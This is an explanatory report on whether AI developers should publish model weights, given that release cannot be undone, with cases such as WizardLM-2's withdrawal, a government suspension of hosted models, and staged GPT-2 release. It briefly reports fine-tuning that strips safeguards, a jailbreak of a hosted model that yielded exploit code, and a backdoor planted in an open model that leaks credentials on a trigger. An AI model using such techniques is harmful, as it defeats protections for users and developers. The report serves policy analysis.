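# Publishing AI model weights when publication cannot be undone: judging restraint against openness

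## The claim that release is final and withholding is not

The asymmetry claim concerns whether an AI developer should publish a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine its behaviour. A developer can publish private weights later but cannot take back published ones. Its proponents conclude that doubt about a model's dangers should count in favour of keeping its weights private.

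The argument mattered less when freely downloadable models were far behind the best private ones. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), that gap narrowed during 2025, and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba became particularly important publishers of weights.

### Weights, downloads and hosted models

A model's weights determine what output it gives for an input. The NTIA, the US government's telecommunications and information agency, describes them in a 2024 report as numerical values that a model acquires by training on many examples. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger of two models that the company published in August 2025 has 116.8 billion parameters (the individual numbers), stored in a 60.8 GiB file. That fits on an ordinary portable drive. Training the model took 2.1 million hours of computing on Nvidia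 H100 chips, but a copy runs on a single graphics processor with 80 GB of memory. The developer finishes the expensive part before publication, and anyone who downloads the file gets the result for free.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, whether or not the developer also publishes the training data and code. Some writers call such models "open-source", though that term strictly covers more than the weights.

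People who download the weights can run the model on their own machines without telling anyone, which suits a hospital or bank that isn't allowed to send its data to an outside company. They can also change the model through fine-tuning, a short round of further training. Fine-tuning can adapt the model to a language that the original training neglected. It can also remove the safeguards, which are the training and filters that make a model refuse to help with harm, and users can then pass the altered copy to anyone else. The developer can't see or stop such changes, which, as the NTIA points out, usually need far less skill, money and computing power than training a new model.

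A hosted model stays on its provider's servers and users reach it through an app or a programming interface, so the provider can watch for misuse, tighten the safeguards for everyone at once, or close an account. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026) reports that Anthropic, the developer of the hosted model Claude, disclosed that people had used it "in ways that could support biological weapons development", and said that it had banned and reported accounts and used the findings to strengthen its safeguards. A hosted model can also be withdrawn entirely. Constantin's *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban* (2026) recounts how the US government pulled Fable 5, another Anthropic model, in June 2026, which no government could have done if the model had been a file on thousands of private disks.

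The provider's control has limits. Users of hosted models also get round safeguards with cleverly worded prompts. Switching a model off doesn't erase the answers people have already saved, but it does stop further misuse.

### The argument and its missing premises

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, gave the argument one of its fullest statements. Publication, they wrote, has no "undo" function if serious harm follows. A developer who finds a flaw afterwards can issue a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it, and a malicious user has every reason not to. They added that a model too risky to publish today may become safe to publish later, as society grows more resilient and safety methods improve, and so they advised against opening such models "at least not initially". Set out in steps, the argument runs:

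1. Nobody can recall weights after their publication.
2. A developer can publish withheld weights later.
3. The danger of publishing is uncertain now, and developers will know it better later.
4. Therefore a developer in doubt should withhold.

Seger and colleagues apply this conclusion only to highly capable models that might cause extreme harm, and they accept that openness has so far brought large net benefits for most software and AI.

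The argument relies on what economists call option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. A developer can still decide either way until it publishes the weights, which is irreversible. But keeping the choice open is valuable only if later information might change the decision. If nothing will be learned, waiting only delays the same risk, so the argument depends heavily on the third premise.

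A developer may learn less by waiting than the argument suggests. Most research on what these models can do uses models that are already public, so the NTIA warned that evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might arrive only after a release. Developers can still gather some evidence beforehand. Before publishing gpt-oss, OpenAI fine-tuned the larger model to be as harmful as possible in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Its internal safety group concluded that even this version did not reach the company's "High" threshold of danger in those areas. OpenAI was judging its own product, but it obtained this evidence while it could still decide not to publish.

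A test of this kind can only measure what current methods can get out of a model. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, under the post *we have no plan for preventing loss of control in open*, gave the example of Llama 3 405B, which Meta published in July 2024. Techniques that became available later made it possible to turn it into a reasoning model, one that works through a problem at length before answering. Publication is therefore riskier than a test on the day would indicate, because the weights cannot be recalled while what people can do with them keeps changing. For the same reason, waiting a year will not settle the question permanently.

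The conclusion does not follow even if we grant all three premises. Suppose a developer is certain to find out within a year whether its model is dangerous. If the people who protect hospital networks badly need the model during that year, the harm from the delay may outweigh the value of the knowledge. Or suppose a thief copies the weights in the second month. Attackers then have the model while defenders do not, and the delay no longer protects anyone. The argument therefore holds only if waiting does little harm and the weights stay withheld, two premises that its defenders often leave unstated.

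*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) represents mathematically how long withholding keeps a capability from a group and how much publication would add. It assumes that each group shut out of a withheld AI model eventually finds an adequate substitute through theft, a leak, a rival's release, or distillation (training another model on the hosted model's outputs). The substitute arrives at random, at a constant rate λ per year, so the chance that a group still has no substitute after *t* years is e^(−λt). If the capability is worth *q* to the group, publishing today adds *q* × e^(−λt) to the value the group could otherwise expect to have by then.

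Commey's baseline sets λ at 0.95 for well-equipped attackers and 0.70 for scattered defenders, which means average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years. At these rates, the formula implies that publication adds about 39 per cent of *q* for the attackers at one year and about 50 per cent for the defenders. If the capability is equally useful to both, withholding has deprived the defenders of more than the attackers. But opportunistic attackers with no other route have a λ close to zero, so publication adds nearly all of *q* for them, and withholding works against them as intended.

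The rates are assumptions, and Commey does not claim that they favour publication. The paper compares four policies, from hosted access to almost unrestricted release, and each comes out best under some set of plausible-looking numbers. The paper counts irreversibility as a one-time loss from publishing. Commey notes that closed control can also lead to one-time losses, such as when someone breaches the provider or a government captures it, but the baseline sets these to zero. Anyone who relies on the asymmetry claim makes a similar assumption, usually without stating it.

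### Common ground on recall, and the dispute over what follows

Few participants in the debate dispute that release is final. When OpenAI delayed its open-weight model in July 2025 for more safety tests, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that once weights are out, "they can't be pulled back", Gizmodo reported. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, had told a US Senate subcommittee two years earlier that an uncontrolled release is "entirely out of your hands", according to NDTV's *AI Godfather Calls Dario Amodei's Mindset 'Medieval', Questions OpenAI exit* (2026). *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024), an academic paper more sympathetic to openness, also calls the release of weights irreversible, though it argues for judging open models by the risk they add to existing technology.

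In the summer of 2026, supporters of open weights also conceded that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They did so in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter urging Washington not to restrict open-weight models. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, had come close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost, and the Trump administration was weighing action against open models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other signatories issued the letter on 24 July. OpenAI and Google were missing that day, as Constantin (2026) noted in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, but both had joined by 3 August, when the list passed 270 names.

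That admission is better evidence for the first premise than anything Anthropic has published, because it does not help the signatories' case. Anthropic's own statements are open to suspicion because companies with closed models stand to gain from scrutiny of open ones, as Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) observes. Critics such as David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, warn of regulatory capture, in which safety rules shield the largest firms from competitors. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Amodei in November 2026 of exaggerating the dangers to stay in control. Even if these charges about motive are true, published weights are no easier to recall.

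Amodei replied to the letter on 27 July in a post on Anthropic's website. He wrote that released weights "cannot be withdrawn" and that guardrails and monitoring are very hard to apply to them. Yet he opposed a ban, called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good, and asked for mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release. He did not conclude that developers in doubt should withhold. He rejected the letter's view that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, with biology as his chief worry, but he wanted tests to settle that too. He took the third premise seriously by proposing to collect the information while the choice is still open. His proposal leaves open what a developer should do when the results are unclear, which is the case that the asymmetry claim addresses.

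Others start from the same fact but disagree about who should bear the burden of proof. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report from the Centre for Future Generations, would make openness depend on rigorous risk assessment and demonstrated safety, which puts the burden on the publisher. In *Responsibility follows control* (2026), Dries Buytaert, the founder of the open-source software project Drupal, calls irreversibility the strongest argument for restricting a release but would still allow publication by default. He thinks a government should block a release only on clear evidence that it would make catastrophic harm much easier than existing models and tools already do, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger.

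Buytaert's test applies to governments, while the asymmetry claim is about what developers should do. Developers may withhold their own work on weaker grounds than a government needs to forbid its release. A developer could therefore accept both, but they conflict when a government writes the presumption in favour of withholding into law.

Critics of the argument that weights should be withheld because release is final have three main replies. The first is that the danger of a published model fades as stronger models appear, or was small from the start because other models already offered much the same. OpenAI found that existing open models nearly matched even its deliberately harmful version of gpt-oss on most of the biological tests. The second is that withholding also does irreversible harm, including the concentration of power that the letter's signatories fear and the damage to innovation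 and liberty that Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* (2026) ranks above any security risk. The third is that withheld weights may leak, in which case the developer has accepted the drawbacks of withholding without keeping the weights contained.

All of these replies leave the first premise standing and turn on facts about a particular model and its keeper. Anyone who has to make or judge a release decision therefore needs answers to five questions:

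- **What can be taken back?** Publication may be final for the weights as a whole and still leave room to limit who finds them easily, and a hosted model's provider cannot undo everything either.
- **Are withheld weights later released?** The second premise says that a developer can publish later. If developers seldom do, withholding is closer to a permanent decision than it looks.
- **What does waiting cost?** The cost includes research, defensive work and ordinary use that would have happened in the meantime, and it grows with the length of the wait.
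- **How long does the danger last?** A harm that persists for decades weighs far more against publication than one that better defences or newer models overtake within months.
- **How likely are the weights to escape?** The higher the chance of theft, leak or close imitation during the wait, the less a developer gains by withholding.

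## What can be taken back after weights are published

A developer that regrets a release can delete its download page within minutes. Platforms, courts and regulators can reach some of the copies other people have already made, so the effect of withdrawing a release depends on where those copies are and who is using them.

### How copies spread

Most releases start on a hosting platform such as Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing AI models, or GitHub, its counterpart for code. Deleting the original page stops further downloads from it but doesn't affect copies already on other machines.

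People who have the file can upload it again under their own accounts. A platform can remove these mirrors, and it can block exact duplicates by comparing digital fingerprints, which are short codes computed from a file's contents. But someone has to notice the mirrors first, and platforms enforce their rules unevenly. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* describes how Hugging Face took down several models that generated clips of the Chinese president singing but left up models that did essentially the same with Joe Biden. Copyright complaints may also fail, because it is unsettled whether weights, which a computer calculates, qualify for copyright. Meta still sent such complaints when its LLaMA model leaked in 2023.

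In a peer-to-peer network such as a torrent, everyone who downloads a file also shares pieces of it, so there is no central server to switch off. Some developers release models this way from the start. The French company Mistral released its first model in September 2023 by posting a torrent link on social media, which 404 Media covered in *$260 Million AI Company Releases Undeletable Chatbot*. A court can order a website to remove the link or an identified person to stop sharing the file, but the torrent still works as long as one person keeps a complete copy online.

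Changing the licence affects even fewer people. New terms bind those who obtain the model under them, and earlier users generally keep the rights they had. OpenAI published gpt-oss under the Apache 2.0 licence, whose terms include an irrevocable copyright grant. Meta's stricter Llama licences require users to delete the model if Meta ends the agreement over a breach. A company with a legal department will probably delete it, but someone who downloaded the model to commit a crime won't.

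Users also change the file. They compress it by storing the weights less precisely, fine-tune it for a new task, or merge it with another model. Each change gives the file a new fingerprint, so a filter for exact duplicates will miss it. According to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, people have downloaded models from Alibaba's Qwen family more than a billion times, and about 40 per cent of new derivative models on Hugging Face build on Qwen. To recall Qwen, Alibaba would have to trace all these derivatives and persuade or compel their owners, many in other countries and acting within their licence, to delete them.

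Copies also remain on private disks. A download counter records how often people fetched a file, but it gives little information about who still has it. Courts can order a known person or company to delete a copy, but they can't enforce an order against someone nobody can identify. Someone who has kept the file offline for two years can upload it again at any time, and the removal process then has to start over.

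Some holders remove a model's safeguards on purpose, while others lose them by accident. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* summarises a joint paper in which Microsoft and Nvidia warn that fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model can weaken its safeguards without reducing its performance. Some researchers are trying to build safeguards that keep working after a model is downloaded, but a developer cannot add them to copies that people already have.

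A takedown can even make the remaining copies more dangerous to honest users. Microsoft and Nvidia advise firms to check a model's cryptographic signature, which proves that the file matches the one its developer published. Once the developer deletes its page, people who still want the model have to get it from strangers, and the signature may be harder to find. The security company ProjectDiscovery showed the risk of altered copies when it used a public dataset and a rented graphics processor to hide a backdoor in one of Alibaba's Qwen models. The altered model revealed a software project's login credentials whenever a secret trigger appeared.

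### Microsoft's attempt to withdraw WizardLM-2

In April 2024 Microsoft tried to take back a model within hours of publishing it. Researchers at Microsoft Research Asia had fine-tuned Mixtral-8x22B, an open-weight model from Mistral, and called the result WizardLM-2. OctoAI, a company that ran open models for paying customers, says the announcement came on a Monday, which would be 15 April. The weights went up on GitHub and Hugging Face.

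The team had skipped required toxicity testing. Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers* (2024) includes an employee's account that Microsoft's Deployment Safety Board had to approve every model before publication, after tests of whether it would produce violent or disturbing content. Microsoft deleted the model from both sites. On 16 April the team apologised on social media in a post that Android Authority reproduced. The team wrote that it had "accidentally missed" the testing because it had not released a model for months and did not know the new process, and that it was now completing the test quickly.

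404 Media reported the following week that several people had downloaded WizardLM-2 in the few hours before its deletion and uploaded it again to GitHub and Hugging Face. Microsoft owns GitHub, so its own platform was hosting a model it had just withdrawn. 404 Media concluded that nobody could now effectively remove the model from the internet. Microsoft declined to comment.

OctoAI had also begun serving the model before the withdrawal, and continued afterward. It offered WizardLM-2 as an experimental model called "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned" and published its own toxicity test results. The withdrawal therefore failed to stop an identifiable, lawful American business that could have taken the model down, as well as anonymous uploaders.

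The episode is good evidence of how fast weights are copied, but weaker evidence of what a determined developer could achieve, because Microsoft had little reason to pursue the copies. The team had missed a test that it was already completing, and nobody had shown that the model was dangerous. A company that believed its model could help to build a weapon would presumably send lawyers to every platform and commercial host. It would remove the visible copies faster than Microsoft did, but people would already have downloaded the weights. Copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator, also remained available after its original page was removed.

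WizardLM-2 was also built on Mixtral-8x22B, a public model that Microsoft did not control. Even if Microsoft had recalled every copy of WizardLM-2, Mixtral-8x22B would have remained available, and another team could have fine-tuned it in a similar way. Recalling a derivative of a public model can remove only what the derivative added.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic launched two hosted models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026, both built on the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity work.

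On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department that barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from accessing two of its models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the ban covered the company's foreign employees too. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

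Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, ran a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting every minute. The model last answered just before 9:58 p.m. Eastern time. The next attempt, at 9:59, returned an error, four hours and 38 minutes after the letter arrived. Microsoft had also needed only hours to delete WizardLM-2, but people who had downloaded that model could keep running it, whereas no customer had a copy of Fable 5.

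The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. They got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic maintains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that this was routine defensive work, and that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. The company was defending its own product, and the government never published its reasons. But if the comparison is right, the government withdrew a model that it was able to withdraw while the same ability stayed available elsewhere. Moonshot is a Chinese developer that usually publishes its weights, and no letter to an American company could have switched off copies of a Kimi model.

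The suspension ended in stages. On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to trusted partners, more than 100 US companies and federal agencies according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July, just under 19 days after it had disappeared.

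Fable 5 came back with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and blocks suspicious ones. Anthropic reports that the classifier stops the technique from the Amazon report in over 99 per cent of cases and passes blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. It also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Both effects applied to every user from the day Fable 5 returned, a change that the maker of an open-weight model could not have imposed.

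The harm to users from the suspension is harder to establish. Anthropic objected to the recall of a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", but that figure counts the people who could use Fable 5, not those who had come to depend on it in three days. Isaacus, a company that develops AI for legal work, instead expected little practical disruption because Fable 5 was so new and Mythos 5 so restricted (*Our response to the US ban on Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Isaacus was probably closer to the truth about the direct losses, since Anthropic's other models stayed online throughout and most customers had an alternative. A similar order against a model that hospitals or software firms had relied on for a year would do far more harm, but it is hard to estimate how much from these 19 days.

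Some customers objected, and one, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued to have the order set aside. When subscribers got Fable 5 back, their plans covered it for up to half of their weekly allowance until 7 July, after which they had to pay extra. McCann (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*, warned businesses not to expect a simple return to normal, because both the safeguards and the terms of access had changed.

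At the G7 summit that month, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, said that if the United States could "turn off the switch" from one day to the next, it would hurt the economies that build on American AI and the companies that sell it, the National Law Review reports. The US government had issued its order in an unpublished letter, against Anthropic's wishes. Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding, and Bove, citing Politico, writes that its chief executive had earlier resisted requests to pull Fable 5 voluntarily. A hosted model can be withdrawn and restored, as the asymmetry claim assumes, but someone other than the developer may decide when, and the developer's customers have no say.

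### Whom partial measures stop

Even if the file is permanent, people still need somewhere to find it, a machine to run it on and, for a business, permission to use it. Restricting these can reduce the use of a published model without recalling it. The effect differs greatly between law-abiding firms, casual users who will try whatever is easy, and attackers willing to spend time and money.

| Measure | Lawful firms | Casual users | Determined attackers |
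|---|---|---|---|
| Hosting platforms remove the model | Deters new adopters; existing copies keep running | Stops those who look only on the usual sites | Little effect, since mirrors and torrents remain |
| Cloud providers refuse to run it | Stops firms that rent all their computing | Removes ready-made apps and services | A delay, until they find another provider or buy hardware |
| Company rules, licences or sanctions forbid it | Stops most of them | Little effect at home | No effect |
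| The model needs very large hardware | An expense that many can meet | Prevents use on a home computer | Stops poorly funded groups and slows the rest |

Legal pressure works best on lawful firms because they have the most to lose. In the summer of 2026 the debate in Washington turned to making companies liable for hosting Chinese models, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table", Lawfare reported. Such measures would not themselves delete any copies. A bank's lawyers would have a targeted model removed from its servers within days, but a criminal group could ignore the measures and keep its copy.

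This is nearly the opposite of what safety requires, since the restrictions fall first on the users least likely to cause harm. Just Security makes a related objection to export controls on open models: developers would have to check the identity of everyone who wanted the weights, which would destroy open access, and the controls would do little about domestic misuse.

Partial measures are more useful when the danger comes from large numbers of casual users. If a model makes it easy to produce abusive images of classmates, most of the harm would come from people using a convenient app, and few of them would learn to run a model from a torrent after the app closed. Closing the apps and hosting pages could then prevent much of the harm. The same steps would do very little to stop a skilled group from using a model to design a pathogen, because that group needs only one copy. A developer considering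 a release should therefore ask which of these dangers its model poses, and count on a later takedown only against casual misuse.

Hardware is the only obstacle in the table that doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to obey. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) lists four Chinese models with more than two trillion parameters, among them Kimi K3. At four bits per parameter, a common level of compression, two trillion parameters take up about 1,000 GB. The weights alone would fill thirteen graphics processors with 80 GB of memory each, compared with one for the larger gpt-oss model. Few people have such a machine at home, but anyone with a moderate budget can rent one by the hour. The file also fits on a portable drive, so a person who can't run the model today can keep it until computers improve.

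Governments can strengthen this obstacle by controlling chips. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after publication if they target the right chokepoints. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 uses computing power as the chokepoint. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that provides more than a set amount of remote computing to companies based in China and certain other countries. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* puts the threshold at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips.

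Thirteen chips are less than 2 per cent of that. The rule could limit how many customers a Chinese company serves with a large model, or how fast it trains the next one, but it would not stop a small group from running one copy of a model that is already public.

### What the law can order

The European Union has the most explicit recall power. Article 93 of its AI Act lets the European Commission request that a provider restrict the availability of a general-purpose model, withdraw it or recall it. The power has applied since 2 August 2026, and a provider that fails to comply risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

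The Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems, the products built on such models. Withdrawal means preventing a product in the supply chain from reaching the market, and recall means getting it back from its users, taking it out of service or disabling it. If those meanings carry over to models, a developer of open weights can comply with a withdrawal by deleting its download pages, but it cannot carry out a recall. It can ask people to delete their copies, and the Commission can fine it if the result is unsatisfactory, but the fine would not remove the remaining copies. A provider of a hosted model could quickly comply with either request. Article 93 may therefore matter most before a release, by giving developers a reason to hesitate over publishing a model that they might later have to recall and couldn't.

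California's 2024 bill SB 1047 would have required developers to build in the ability to promptly carry out a "full shutdown" of models whose training cost more than 100 million dollars and used more than 10^26 computing operations. The final text limited this requirement to training runs, models and derivatives "controlled by a developer", so it did not cover copies on other people's machines.

Without that limit, publishing the weights of a covered model would have been unlawful, because no developer could have promised to shut down a stranger's copy. But the limit also exempted the copies that are hardest to shut down. The bill also required developers to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure, a concern that became less theoretical after the Fable 5 suspension. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. SB 53, a narrower law he signed a year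 later, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but contains no shutdown duty.

US export law deliberately exempted published weights. In January 2025 the Commerce Department created a control on the weights of models trained with at least 10^26 operations, which would have required a licence to send them to any other country. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*, the control did not apply to published weights, or to private weights if the model had taken less computing to train than the most powerful published one. Each larger open-weight release would thus have freed more closed models from control, on the reasoning that it makes little sense to restrict a model weaker than one anyone can download.

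The department believed that no model at the time met the threshold, and the government never enforced the rule. The November 2026 regulation repealed it, including the control on weights. American export law now has no category specifically for the weights of advanced models, published or private.

The government's action against Fable 5 rested instead on a letter to a single company. The law firm Mayer Brown, in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, calls two parts of it novel. The Commerce Department treated an AI model itself as a controlled item, whereas the 2025 rule had covered only weights. It also treated remote access to the model as an export, although it had published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet is not an export. A bill then before Congress would have given the department authority over remote access,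 which suggests that legislators thought it lacked that authority.

If courts accepted the department's reading, the government could regulate access to a hosted model at any time. For open weights, this power would be useful only before publication, while the government could still tell the developer to withhold the file. Even then, the developer could object on constitutional grounds. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as protected speech and recommends that any licensing system include free-speech protections in case they do.

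China faces the same limit. On 16 October 2026 its Ministry of Commerce proposed requiring licences to export the weights and core technology of leading models. The draft would cover a model if it took at least 10^26 operations to train, has at least two trillion parameters, or ranks among the world's top ten on any of several measures. ChinaTalk notes that no released Chinese model was thought to have passed the computing threshold, while four had passed the size threshold. Until the final version takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance.

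The Chinese proposal does not cover technology that is already public, whether through open weights or scientific papers. ChinaTalk points out that this gives a company with a large model nearly ready a reason to publish it before the rule becomes final, because afterwards it might need a licence.

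## Whether withheld weights are released later, and what closed control locks in

Anthropic restored Fable 5 within a day of the government lifting its controls. In most countries a developer needs no permission to publish weights it once withheld, but most prominent models that companies have held back are still private.

### What became of withheld models

The table covers nine models from OpenAI, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. The developer announced or sold each model before publishing its weights.

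| Model | Announced | What became of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, largest version (OpenAI) | February 2019 | Published in November 2019 |
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 2020 | No release known |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | No release known; left ChatGPT in April 2025 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | May 2024 | No release known; left ChatGPT in February 2026 |
| Grok-1 (xAI) | November 2023 | Published in March 2024 |
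| Grok 2.5 (xAI) | 2024 | Published in August 2025 under a restrictive licence |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | February 2025 | Promised for about February 2026; overdue at last report |
| Llama Behemoth (Meta) | April 2025 | Delayed; no release known |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | April 2026 | Private at launch |

Three of the nine models had their weights released, or three of eight if Muse Spark is too recent to count. The sample is far too small to give a reliable rate, and another selection of models would give a different one. A stated plan to publish seems to matter. The developers of GPT-2, the three Grok models and Behemoth all said at some point that they would publish the weights, and three of those five models were released. No comparable plan is known for the other four, and none of their weights have been released.

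OpenAI's record is the longest. Goldman (2025) describes gpt-oss as the company's first open-weight language model since GPT-2, so OpenAI released the weights of neither GPT-3 nor GPT-4 in the nearly six years between those two releases. Its executives did not rule out later releases. The Decoder reported that in Munich in 2023, Altman predicted "very good open-source models" in a few years, once developers knew the limits of the technology and how to make it safe. In early 2025 he told Reddit users that OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history over openness, according to eWeek's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI Has Been on “The Wrong Side of History”*. Kevin Weil, then the chief product officer, added that the company was considering releasing more of its past models.

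OpenAI then published a new model, gpt-oss, and kept the old ones private. For most users this was the better outcome, because gpt-oss is far more capable than GPT-3. Counting only releases of old weights therefore understates how much a closed developer may eventually share. But a new model does not help someone who needs an old one, for example to study how GPT-4 behaved or to keep a product working exactly as before.

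xAI has made a habit of opening a model once its successor is established. It published Grok-1, with 314 billion parameters, about five months after the date of the version it released, and it used the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, as The Verge reported. When xAI launched Grok 3 in February 2025, it promised to open Grok 2 within a few months, according to Tweakers' *xAI brengt AI-model Grok 3 uit voor betalende abonnees*. The weights of Grok 2.5 arrived six months later. Jiang, in *Elon Musk’s xAI joins open-source AI race against China*, quotes Musk calling it the company's "best model last year". Outlook Business' *Elon Musk's xAI Open-Sources Grok 2.5* notes that the new licence limited what businesses could build from it.

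Musk said at the time that Grok 3 would follow in about six months. TechBriefly (2026) reported that he answered "Yes" when asked about it again in February 2026. *Community questions Elon Musk's missed timeline for open-sourcing Grok 3*, a summary of a Reddit discussion and so a weak source, describes the weights as still unreleased a year after the original promise. So even the developer with the clearest habit of late release has become slower and attached more conditions.

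Meta had championed open models but moved towards closure. In AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), Ben Brooks writes that it delayed Behemoth, its largest Llama model, and suggested that it might keep future "superintelligence" models private. He saw OpenAI and Meta settling on the same unspoken policy of opening models that are behind the frontier and keeping their best ones closed. OpenAI approved gpt-oss partly because it was weaker than GPT-5, which the company released two days later.

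The record fits Brooks's description. Developers that at first withheld weights have mostly released them after they had something better to sell, or after others had caught up.

### How OpenAI staged the release of GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, and the company had trained it to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. It could continue a prompt with a page or more of coherent prose, but only about half of its attempts were reasonable, even on familiar topics.

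In OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company listed the abuses it feared, which included misleading news articles, impersonation, faked or abusive social media posts, spam and phishing. It withheld the full model, the training data and the training code, and published only a version with 124 million parameters. (OpenAI first gave this figure as 117 million and later corrected it, along with the sizes of the two middle versions.)

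OpenAI called the decision an experiment and admitted that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It knew that other researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped to limit how many would do so at first and to give the field time to discuss what such systems might do. It promised to revisit the subject in six months.

Some researchers thought the precaution wise, while others dismissed it as a publicity stunt, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019). One day after the announcement, the research group fast.ai published *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), which set out a case for release. The post did not claim to know whether OpenAI should have published the model, but said that the case for doing so had received little careful attention.

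In May, OpenAI released a version with 355 million parameters. It also published samples from all four sizes, so that others could build tools to detect machine-written text, and shared the two largest versions privately with selected partners. The 774-million-parameter version followed in August, and the full model in November, nine months after the announcement.

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports that OpenAI staff meanwhile watched websites and anonymous forums where people had organised disinformation and hate campaigns. They found some discussion of misusing GPT-2 but no working code, and by mid-May the discussion had declined. The people involved showed little technical understanding, and OpenAI attributed their interest to the publicity around its own announcement. The company could not observe state-backed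 groups or sophisticated criminals this way, so its finding of minimal misuse provides the least evidence about the people best able to misuse the model.

OpenAI's partners produced less comforting results. Researchers at Cornell University showed people news articles that GPT-2 had written and a person had selected. OpenAI reported in August that 72 per cent of one group found them credible, compared with 83 per cent for real New York Times articles. A team at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned GPT-2 to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies. OpenAI's detector caught about 95 per cent of the full model's output, but the company thought a detector in public use would need to be at least 99.9 per cent accurate.

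The full model added little to this danger. Cornell's respondents rated the credibility of the 355-million-parameter version at 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million version at 6.72 and the full version at 6.91. OpenAI wrote in November that the small increase between the last two made it more inclined to publish. A developer that releases its smaller models first can learn from them how much size adds to a danger while it still controls the largest.

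By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, planned to publish his replica but changed his mind after talking to researchers. Students at Brown University published theirs, partly to show that it could be done. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that secrecy would no longer work because motivated people could reproduce the results.

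GPT-2 is the clearest case of the second premise holding. OpenAI withheld the model while in doubt, collected evidence, and then published. But it is hard to tell how much that decision was due to the evidence of low misuse and how much to the replicas. If monitoring had shown serious misuse in October, OpenAI could still have withheld its weights, but anyone determined to get the capability could have obtained it anyway.

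GPT-2 was also an easy case for staged release because students could afford to copy it, which put pressure on OpenAI that the owner of a much more expensive model may not feel. Not every later staged release has gone as planned. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted model, but the weights leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

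### Reversing the decision and reversing its consequences

OpenAI published the full GPT-2 model in November, after withholding it since February. Outsiders had still lost nine months in which they might have used it, and the weights were worth less by then because other developers had released larger language models. OpenAI published them partly to give the field a complete example of staged release.

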